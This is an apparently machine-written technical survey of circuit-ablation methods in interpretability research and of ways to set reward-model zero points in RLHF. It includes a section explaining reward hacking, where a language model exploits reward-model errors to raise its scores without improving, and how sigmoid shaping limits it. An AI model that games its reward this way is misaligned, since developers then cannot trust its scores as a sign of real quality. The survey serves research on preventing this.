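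Part of the variation comes from how the scores are averaged, not from the replacement value. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging each set of scores before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first would have given them a substantially higher figure. Their circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. Percentages that large can arise when the full model hardly prefers either name, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

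A circuit for completing Python documentation, in a small transformer without MLP blocks, was similarly sensitive to the replacement value. The researchers who discovered it found that it chose the right word on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Its accuracy dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues resampled individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, and rose sharply again when they used mean values instead.

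### Guessing and being misled

The difference between mean and resample ablation is clearest in a Pythia 2.8B circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The researchers who found the circuit tested it by setting the connections outside it to their mean values. When Miller and colleagues resampled those connections instead, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero.

Replacing the activations that carry an athlete's identity with their mean values removes that identity, so the model can only guess among three sports and is right 33% of the time. Resampling, which uses values from a prompt about another athlete, also removes the identity but adds false information that pushes the answer towards a particular wrong sport, so the model is right 0% of the time.

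The replacement value also changes the bottom of the faithfulness scale, which is the accuracy of an empty circuit. Suppose a circuit has an accuracy of 60% and the full model 100%. The circuit's faithfulness is 40% if the empty circuit's accuracy is 33%, but 60% if that accuracy is 0%.

The zero does not refute the original finding, because the original study looked for where the model recalls the fact, not for every component involved. Ablating the circuit destroyed the model's performance with either replacement, which supports that finding.

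### Toy models with a known answer

In a trained model nobody knows the correct circuit, so a low score can mean that either the circuit or the test is wrong. Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into tiny transformers, avoids this problem because the programmer knows what every part does. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models to test three automatic circuit-search algorithms. None of the three fully recovered the known circuits.

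Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the difference between resampling a connection and zeroing it. One of the models reads a string and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses the position of each character, which it receives through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling that connection from another string changes nothing the head uses, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Zeroing the connection removes the positions, which makes the model fail.

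The answer key listed the connections that the model needs under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it. The algorithms were therefore marked wrong for leaving out connections that were unnecessary under the ablation they used. With a new key based on resample ablation, all three algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

For two of the algorithms, the researchers also changed the search from whole components to connections, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the new key alone. The third algorithm, ACDC, had searched over connections from the start, so its perfect score shows that a mismatch between replacement values alone can make a sound algorithm look faulty.

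### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation over prompts that all call for a name if they want only the mechanism for selecting the right one.

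The compiled model supports this claim. Working out positions is part of the task under zero ablation but already provided under resampling, and neither version is wrong. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactual prompts. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which differs from producing the right name.

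However, the claim doesn't explain all of the differences. Mean and resample ablation over the same prompts both keep whatever is constant across those prompts and delete whatever varies, so by this argument they set the same task. Yet in the sports example one gives 33% and the other 0%. Averaging over seventy prompts instead of seven doesn't change the task either.

The choice of prompts seems to matter more than the type of ablation for defining the task. Like zero ablation, a mean over ordinary web text would remove the information that a name comes next, but it would not insert the unusual value of zero. The claim is therefore convincing about the information a replacement keeps, but spoofing better explains differences between replacements that keep the same information.

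### Circuits under optimal ablation

Li and Janson tried to reduce spoofing by fitting the replacement constants while they searched for the circuit. Their search gives each connection a coefficient between 0 and 1 that mixes the connection's real value with the replacement constant. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients and constants together, with a penalty for each connection the circuit keeps.

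The search on the IOI task was run with four types of ablation. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the ablation loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. If the gap under resample ablation is set at 100, the gap is about 32 for mean, 18 for counterfactual and 12 for optimal ablation.

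Optimal ablation has the smallest gap of any total ablation, so if the search worked, only the size of its lead over mean and resample ablation is informative. It was not guaranteed to beat counterfactual ablation, so its 32% lead over that method is stronger evidence that spoofing had inflated earlier results.

The choice of replacement value also changes how well hand-found circuits compare with other circuits. Besides the IOI circuit, Li and Janson examined one for the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% smaller than the hand-found circuit's on IOI and 42% smaller on Greater-Than. Under the other three types of ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found ones and gaps that were 84–85%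 smaller on IOI and 70–84% smaller on Greater-Than.

These hand-found circuits therefore look fairly close to the best possible under optimal ablation, but seem to miss most of what matters under the other methods. Li and Janson favour the first reading because the circuits rest on a detailed study of how each part works. Their argument assumes that the circuits are good, which is partly what the test should establish. The fitted constants may instead make up for small omissions, so that a flawed circuit looks almost as good as the best one. Random circuits still did very badly in the same study, so the constants can't make up for large omissions, but a hand-found circuit may lack only a few connections.

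### Fixing the reference point in a benchmark

If a circuit's score depends on the replacement value, circuits tested with different replacements are hard to compare. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues address this by using the same source of replacement values for every circuit. Each prompt comes with set counterfactual prompts, and the components outside the circuit take the values they have on those prompts. The benchmark uses counterfactual values partly because each component then takes only values that it actually produces on some input.

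The benchmark computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Its main score is the area between the resulting curve and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better, and random circuits score around 0.7. One of the search methods, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of ablating each connection from gradients. The team ran it with different replacement values:

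| Task and model | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.23 | 0.05 | not run |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | not run |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.18 | not run |

Searching with counterfactual values usually gave the best circuits, sometimes by a wide margin, but the benchmark also scored circuits with counterfactual values, which gave this search an advantage.

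One part of the benchmark allows a check on this advantage because its score doesn't require ablating anything. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how well each search ranked the true connections above the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Searches using mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. Counterfactual ablation lost its lead when the scoring no longer used it, although the differences are small and come from a single artificial model.

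Using a fixed reference point makes benchmark scores comparable, but it does not make the high-scoring circuits more correct than circuits found with another reference point.

### Replacement values as doses

The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues places types of ablation, which the comparisons so far treat as separate methods, on a single line. A dose of 1 is a component's normal value for a statement, and a dose of −1 is its value for the paired statement with the opposite answer.

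Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and −1 for its false partner, so the midpoint, a dose of 0, is 1. If the neuron's mean over the data is also 1, the replacements land at these doses:

| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Resample, from a true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
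| Resample, from a false statement | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Resampling is about equally likely to leave the neuron's signal unchanged or reverse it. The replacement signal averages zero, as in mean ablation, but it is zero on hardly any individual prompt.

Let E be the amount that a later component contributes to the model's preference for the right answer. For doses between −1 and 1, E roughly follows a straight line, which Ahmad and colleagues call an affine law:

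E(dose) = own + γ × dose

The constant "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of zero, and the slope γ measures how strongly it depends on the ablated neuron. Of the 81 later directions, 68 responded to the dose. Of those 68, 52 had a negative slope, so they contributed more as the ablated neuron's signal weakened. The researchers call these 52 directions counterweights.

The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, had a typical error of 9% of the component's range when checked at 0.5 and −0.5. Because the new doses lay between the fitted ones, this shows the response is smooth but does not rule out a gentle curve. Beyond −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

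### Apparent self-repair

In the dose account, a model can appear to repair itself without any component switching on. Suppose a counterweight has own = 0.4 and γ = −1. In the intact model the dose is 1, so the component contributes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which counts against the right answer. Mean ablation of the earlier neuron reduces the dose to 0, so the contribution rises by 1 to +0.4. A researcher may conclude that the component has switched on to compensate, but its own term is 0.4 in both cases, and the rise comes entirely from losing the −1 that offset the earlier neuron's signal.

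Zero ablation in the same example would raise the contribution by 1.5 for the true statement and by 0.5 for the false one, so the apparent repair on a single prompt depends on the replacement value. The average rise over the pair is still 1. Any constant replacement gives the same average if both doses stay in the range where the linear relationship holds, because the two doses in a pair always add up to zero.

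Real doses often fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues studied mean ablation of two name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. The median dose was close to zero for both heads, but 40% of the prompt pairs received a dose outside the range for one head, compared with 8% for the other.

They also tested the law on ten heads that earlier researchers had identified in the circuit's later layers. Seven followed it, and all seven acted as counterweights. One head, already known for suppressing whatever word the model is about to predict, had a slope seven times steeper than the next steepest. Of the seven backup heads in the group, five followed the law and two showed no measurable response to the name movers.

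The account explains most of the apparent repair in these tests. But in the true/false experiment, the researchers chose the later directions because they were visibly linked to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may not be typical. They acknowledge that in other settings some components may really be inactive until an ablation activates them.

### Findings that hold across replacement values

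*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes such components as dormant backups, using evidence from the same IOI circuit. Ablating the three main name-mover heads lowered the model's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. To find backups without knowing them in advance, the researchers ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was the second time.

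They repeated the search with four replacement values. The table shows how well two rankings picked out the eight known backups from 141 heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Replacement | Ranking by effect in the intact model | Ranking by growth in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The ranking by growth was better with every replacement and changed much less from one replacement to another. This is probably because each head received the same replacement in both runs, so the subtraction cancelled some of the distortion. The dose account also predicts a stable ranking because, in the range where the law holds, the average rise depends on a component's slope and not on the constant that replaced the earlier signal.

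Other results from 2026 were similarly stable. Ahmad and colleagues found that the same later directions responded whether they disrupted the model with a swap or with a learned change to its internal signals. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found with both zero and mean ablation that a few heads matter for school maths problems. These findings are about which components matter, whereas the percentages that proved fragile in GPT-2 small measure how much of a behaviour a circuit explains, which is harder to determine.

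Agreement across replacement values does not establish what the backup heads are doing. Together they added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant, and they added 1.68 after the researchers removed the main heads. Their contribution also grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three heads. This gradual rise fits a response that is always active better than one that switches on, although three steps are too few to show that the rise is linear.

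The missing backups also matter for judging whether a circuit is complete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how differently a circuit and the full model respond to losing the main name movers. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit cut this difference from 0.47 to 0.24. The difference was 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues documented. The researchers used only mean ablation for this test, so the improvement is not yet as well supported as the ranking.

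## How a reward model's zero point is set

Preference data don't determine a reward model's zero point, so developers set it themselves. Their methods differ mainly in whether the resulting scores can be compared across prompts.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models learn from comparisons because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when scoring responses. The researchers asked them to pick the best of four responses instead, and later work mostly has people compare two.

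The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each response a positive strength, and the chance that a person prefers a response is its share of the pair's total strength. If the strength is exp(r), where r is the reward, then for two responses with rewards r₁ and r₂

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives

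P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Training looks for rewards that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is a prompt, y⁺ the response that a person preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected.

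Adding an offset C(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the loss on each pair unchanged, because C(x) cancels in the difference (r(x, y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + C(x)). This holds even if C(x) is 5 for one prompt and −300 for another. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a preference probability of σ(1) = 0.731, and so do scores of 7 and 6. The four-way choice that Ziegler and colleagues used has the same property, because the offset multiplies all four strengths by the same factor, exp(C(x)).

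A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards for other replies to the same prompt. A difference of one point corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring reply is preferred. Suppose two replies to a question about cooking score 7 and 6, and two replies to a question about tax score 2 and 1. It doesn't follow that the worse cooking reply is better than the better tax reply, because nobody compared them.

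A trained reward model still has to output some number, so its scores contain offsets that nobody chose. The last layer typically computes r = w·h + b, where h is a vector that summarises the prompt and response, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Raising b raises the scores of both responses in a comparison equally, so the gradient of the loss with respect to b is zero, and training on this loss leaves b at its initial value. Offsets for particular prompts enter through h, which depends on the prompt as well as the response. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models give some prompts higher scores whatever the quality of the response.

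*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) contrasts comparisons between responses with labels that rate single responses as good or bad. A reward model trained on such labels learns the log-odds that a response is good, so a score of zero means a 50% chance that the response is good.

### One zero for the whole dataset

The earliest remedy was to shift all the scores by one constant. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing and simulated-robot systems from human comparisons, and normalized the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for language models, setting the mean reward to 0 and the variance to 1 over the starting language model's responses to prompts from the dataset.

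*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes normalizing rewards separately for each batch of responses during training. The developer subtracts the batch's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Zero then corresponds to the average reward in the current batch, so the zero point rises as the language model improves.

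A more informative choice is to set zero at the mean score of human-written text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, then shifted its scores so that the dataset's human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) did the same for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, adding a bias so that human labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

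With this choice, a positive score suggests that a response is better than typical human work, which can be a modest standard. In the summary experiments, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback over the reference summaries 61% of the time.

None of these shifts removes prompt-specific offsets, because each subtracts the same number from every score in the dataset or batch. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states that earlier work gave rewards a mean of zero "for all x". Taken literally, this would give each prompt its own zero, but Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. set only an average over many prompts to zero, so an individual reference summary could still score well above or below it.

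### Penalties during training

Developers can also add a term to the loss that pulls rewards towards zero during training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) does this because it combines several reward models, and their separate offsets would otherwise make the combination meaningless. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, a second scores them at 6 and 7, and a cautious developer uses the lower score for each response. The minimums are 2 and 1, so A wins. But subtracting 10 from both of the second model's scores, which changes none of its preferences, makes the minimums −4 and −3, so B wins.

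The remedy in *Helping or Herding?* is to penalise the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair:

penalty = η × average of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The paper adds the penalty term to a quantity to be maximised, but the term has to be subtracted to have the stated effect. The penalty is smallest when the midpoint of the pair is zero. In the example, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second, so the minimums tie, as they should when two models disagree equally strongly. The weight η can be small because a change of offset doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss.

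This penalty removes prompt-specific offsets, as far as the network can fit it. Zero is then the midpoint between the scores of the responses that happened to be in the data for that prompt. If one prompt came with two excellent responses and another with two poor ones, the scores of both pairs would centre on zero.

A similar penalty squares each reward separately. Fu and colleagues include it among the methods they test. It looks almost the same, but a little algebra shows a difference:

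r₁² + r₂² = ½(r₁ + r₂)² + ½(r₁ − r₂)²

The first term on the right centres the two rewards on zero, and the second shrinks the gap between them. Penalising the square of each reward therefore changes the preferences the model predicts, while penalising the square of their sum changes only the offset, at least if the network can adjust the offset and the gap independently.

Centring during training hasn't become universal. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that handle images as well as text, tested the squared-sum penalty with weights up to 0.1 but left it out of its recommended set-up.

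Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead penalise the squared mean of all the rewards in a batch, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. This sets a zero for the batch, but offsets for individual prompts can cancel out. If the cooking replies score 3 and 2 and the tax replies −2 and −3, the batch mean and the penalty are both 0, although the two prompts are still 5 points apart. The penalty on pairs would be 25 for each prompt, before weighting.

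Over many random batches, the method does penalize prompt-specific offsets somewhat, because pairs with extreme midpoints push the mean of their batch away from zero. For batches of n pairs, the average penalty is the square of the overall mean plus the variance of the pairs' midpoints divided by n, so the penalty on these offsets is weak when batches are large.

Hong and colleagues wanted to stop reward models from fitting their training data too closely, rather than to give scores a meaning. They found that ordinary Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the vectors h more and more uneven, and that the penalty reduces this. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, in per cent:

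| Weight of the penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy by almost 8 points on pairs with subtle differences but lowered it by 6.5 points on easy pairs. Overall accuracy did not change. The zero point can't have caused either change, because the benchmark only compares responses to the same prompt. The penalty must have changed the reward differences that the model learned. The model in the row with weight 0 was published by another team, so small differences in training may also contribute.

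Although the overall score stayed flat, the improvement on hard pairs may matter in practice. When Hong and colleagues trained a language model against the regularised reward model, its answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test were 40% shorter and its win rate rose by 7%.

### Subtracting the reward of a reference response

The most direct way to remove an offset is to subtract the reward of another response to the same prompt:

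centred reward = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Both terms contain C(x), so it cancels exactly. σ(centred reward) is the predicted probability that a person prefers the response to the reference, so a centred reward of 0 means a 50% chance and 1 means 73%.

The table shows each method applied to the cooking and tax replies, assuming that the lower-scoring reply to each question is the reference and that the penalties are fully effective on these pairs.

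| Method | Cooking replies | Tax replies | Removes prompt-specific offsets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 6 | 2, 1 | No |
| Mean of 0 over the dataset | 3, 2 | −2, −3 | No |
| Mean of 0 over reference responses | 3.5, 2.5 | −1.5, −2.5 | No |
| Penalty on the batch mean | 3, 2 | −2, −3 | Weakly, over many batches |
| Penalty on the sum of each pair | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | Yes |
| Reward of a reference response subtracted | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |

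The scores in the last row can be compared across prompts only as measures of how far each reply beats its own reference. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, which is a sensible standard for a request for dangerous information. Such refusals would be useless as a reference for helpfulness, because almost any reply is more helpful.

For helpfulness, they therefore used a high but achievable score. They drew 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and estimated the reward that 85% of its responses fall below. An offset that shifts all 64 scores equally also shifts this threshold by the same amount, so it still cancels. In practice, they trained two small predictors, one for the mean reward on a prompt and one for the spread, and computed the threshold from a normal distribution. The offset then cancels only to the extent that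 the first predictor captures it.

### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid shaping

Once a reward has a reference, developers can make it flatten out above that point. This is a form of reward shaping, which means transforming a reward before training on it. Two common choices are

- sigmoid: σ(r − r_ref), which flattens on both sides of the reference
- log-sigmoid: log σ(r − r_ref), which flattens above the reference but is almost a straight line far below it

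Both preserve the order of the responses, but the size of the gap between two responses now depends on the reference. For two responses with scores of 2 and 1, the gaps are:

| Reference score | Gap in raw reward | Gap after sigmoid | Gap after log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.380 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.989 |

Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, and the sigmoid is applied to each reward minus a reference. With a reference of 1, the gap between the results is σ(1) − σ(0) = 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231. With a reference of −3, both responses are far better than the reference, and the gap is only σ(5) − σ(4) = 0.011. With a reference of 6, both are far worse than the reference, and the sigmoid provides little training signal for improvement, while the log-sigmoid preserves almost all of the difference in reward.

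Shaping also makes hidden offsets matter. Applying a sigmoid to raw rewards uses a reference of 0 for every prompt. The gap between shaped rewards is then 0.150 for scores of 2 and 1 but 0.002 for scores of 7 and 6, although both pairs represent the same preference. Offsets that arose by accident in training therefore determine which prompts the language model learns from.

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of the goal:

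1. Call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref).
2. The aim is a language model that writes what the starting model would write if it kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each response's starting probability by its probability of being good, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.
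3. Developers usually train with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible outcome of such training multiplies each starting probability by exp(u/γ), where u is the reward used in training and γ is the weight of the penalty.
4. With γ = 1, the two match if exp(u) is the probability of being good, so u = log σ(r − r_ref). Other values of γ make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

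The derivation singles out the log-sigmoid for a given reference response, much as the axioms for integrated gradients single out a formula for a given baseline. The reference response itself still has to be chosen.

### Why shaping limits reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a language model exploits errors in the reward model to get ever higher scores without getting better. Very high scores are especially suspect because few responses in the training data were that good, so the reward model is off-distribution there. With a raw reward, raising a score from 10 to 11 is worth as much as raising it from 0 to 1.

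Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat a reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference. Training on the raw reward still multiplies the probability of the better response relative to the other by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, so the language model gains more by improving responses that are still below the reference.

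They tested this on two Anthropic conversation datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The language model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and two larger models judged the results. Log-sigmoid rewards gave better results than raw rewards at every distance from the starting model, with both judges. They also led to fewer very high and very low scores. The trained models relied less on two known tricks, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

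In the helpfulness test, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than using raw rewards.

Fu and colleagues prefer the sigmoid because it is bounded on both sides. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), scores a response by its average predicted chance of beating several reference responses from the starting model:

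reward = average of σ(r − r_ref) over the reference responses

The language model begins as a copy of the starting model, so r − r_ref is near zero at first, where the sigmoid is steepest. Learning is therefore fast at the start and slows as r rises above r_ref.

The table gives their results for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. The figures are length-adjusted win rates, in per cent, against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

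| Reward used in training | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Mean 0 and fixed spread | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Raw, from a reward model trained with a penalty on squared rewards | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Log-sigmoid around the 85% reference | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

With raw rewards, the language model first improved and then collapsed completely. Setting the mean and spread of the rewards did not prevent this, but PAR did. At their best checkpoints, all the methods were about equally good, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would lose little by using raw rewards. To find that moment, the developer would need a judge other than the reward model, because the reward model's scores keep rising. During a second pass of training, PAR maintained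 its win rate, but min-max rescaling did not.

Min-max rescaling came within 4 points of PAR after one pass, although it uses the same zero for every prompt. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the reward bounded. The reference still helps, since each S-shaped curve that Fu and colleagues tried worked better on centred rewards than on uncentred ones. One reference response per prompt worked as well as ten, but a plain sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

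They also compared the predicted chance of beating the references with the judge's verdicts. The two agreed well up to a predicted chance of about 80%, above which the actual win rate fell suddenly. A sigmoid helps here because the reward can increase only a little above that level.

Models trained with the log-sigmoid beat those trained on raw rewards throughout Wang and colleagues' study, but did worse than the starting model in Fu and colleagues' later one. The two studies used different models and judges. Wang and colleagues also compared language models that had moved equally far from the starting model, while Fu and colleagues compared them after equal amounts of training. The evidence therefore doesn't settle which curve is better.

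### Adding several rewards

Developers often want a language model to have several good qualities, and they usually add the rewards for each. With raw rewards, the zero points don't affect how responses to the same prompt compare, because the offsets shift every response's total by the same amount. But when rewards are added, an excellent score for one quality can make up for a poor score for another.

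Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses, judged on two qualities against a reference for each:

| | Chance of beating the reference on quality A | Chance on quality B | Sum of centred raw rewards | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Response 2 | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sums are equal, so training would treat the responses alike, although the second is more likely than not to fail on quality A. The sum of the log-sigmoid rewards is instead the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given prompt and response, that product is the chance that the response is good in both respects. Training on this sum favours the first response by a factor of about 1.8.

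The references determine how much each quality counts in this sum, as weights otherwise would. If the helpfulness reference is low, most responses soon exceed it, so further training concentrates on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues set each reference to the starting model's median reward for that quality when they only picked the best of several samples. When they trained the model, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say these settings are probably not the best.

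Picking the best of several samples involves little reward hacking, yet the log-sigmoid sum still did better in that test than a weighted sum of raw rewards. This suggests that requiring both helpfulness and harmlessness has a benefit beyond reducing reward hacking. Changing the reference can therefore alter how a model trades one quality against the other, even though both reward models stay the same.

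### Setting the zero and setting the scale

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of them moves the zero point without changing the loss. Multiplying the rewards changes their scale and therefore the predicted preferences. For example, doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 0.731 to 0.881, so the preference data help determine how far apart the scores should be.

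Giving rewards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 changes both their zero point and their scale. For the cooking and tax replies, the standard deviation is about 2.55, so a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.39. If the new scores were read as Bradley-Terry rewards, the preference probability would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled rewards because they subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight of that penalty. A fixed spread keeps the balance between reward and penalty steady when they retrain the reward model.

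A method can also change how strongly each comparison affects training, without touching the zero. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of an update under the Bradley-Terry loss depends on two quantities:

size of update ≈ (1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The second is the distance between the vectors for the two responses. (The formula is exact for the weights of the last layer and an approximate upper limit, up to a constant, for the whole network.)

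Suppose a model wrongly ranks two nearly identical programs, a distance of 0.2 apart, by one point, and correctly ranks two very different replies, a distance of 2 apart, by one point. The update from the programs is 0.731 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15. The update from the replies is 0.269 × 2 ≈ 0.54, which is more than three times as large even though the model already ranks them correctly.

NormBT divides each pair's loss by the distance between its vectors, then multiplies it by a running average of that distance to keep the overall size of the updates stable. In four combinations of model and training data, this raised the average score on RewardBench, another test of reward models, by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Most of the gain was on reasoning questions, where the two responses are often nearly the same. Accuracy on those questions rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Without the running average, one model's overall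 score fell from 73.6 to 67.8, which is lower than with ordinary training.

Like the original Bradley–Terry loss, the NormBT loss uses only the difference r⁺ − r⁻, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The normalisation therefore doesn't set a zero point, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

### Prompt offsets and response biases

A reward model can also have a bias that belongs to the response instead of the prompt. One way to separate the two is to write the reward as

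r(x, y) = C(x) + b(y) + m(x, y)

where C(x) depends only on the prompt, b(y) only on the response, and m(x, y) on how well they fit together. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, C(x) cancels but b(y) generally does not. If a reward model adds a point for length whatever the question, the longer response gains that point in every comparison.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, make a related split of the gap between two rewards. The prompt-free part is the preference the model would show without information about the prompt, and the prompt-related part is what that information adds. "Prompt-free" here refers to biases like b(y), and removing a prompt-specific offset doesn't change this part.

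In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a larger reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses lowers the loss even if the gap doesn't depend on the prompt. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning that people tend to choose longer or better-formatted responses. Mao and colleagues counter this by giving priority to training pairs with a small prompt-free gap, which the model can't rank correctly from the responses alone. One of their tests uses data in which people chose the longer response in 80% of pairs and the shorter one in the other 20%, so a model that learned only to prefer longer responses would rank 80% of the pairs correctly.

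*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also tries to tie the reward more closely to the prompt, by adding a measure of semantic alignment to the Bradley-Terry loss. The added term improved accuracy on Chat-Hard, a set of difficult conversational comparisons, by more than 4% for reward models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Subtracting a reference response's reward removes C(x) but only changes the bias from b(y) to b(y) − b(y_ref), so a long response still has an advantage over a short reference. If every response to a prompt is compared with the same reference, b(y_ref) is a constant, and the difference in bias between the responses doesn't change.

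## When a reward offset cancels and when it changes what is learned

Subtracting the reward of a reference response shifts all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount. Whether this changes what a language model learns depends on how developers use the rewards. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses.

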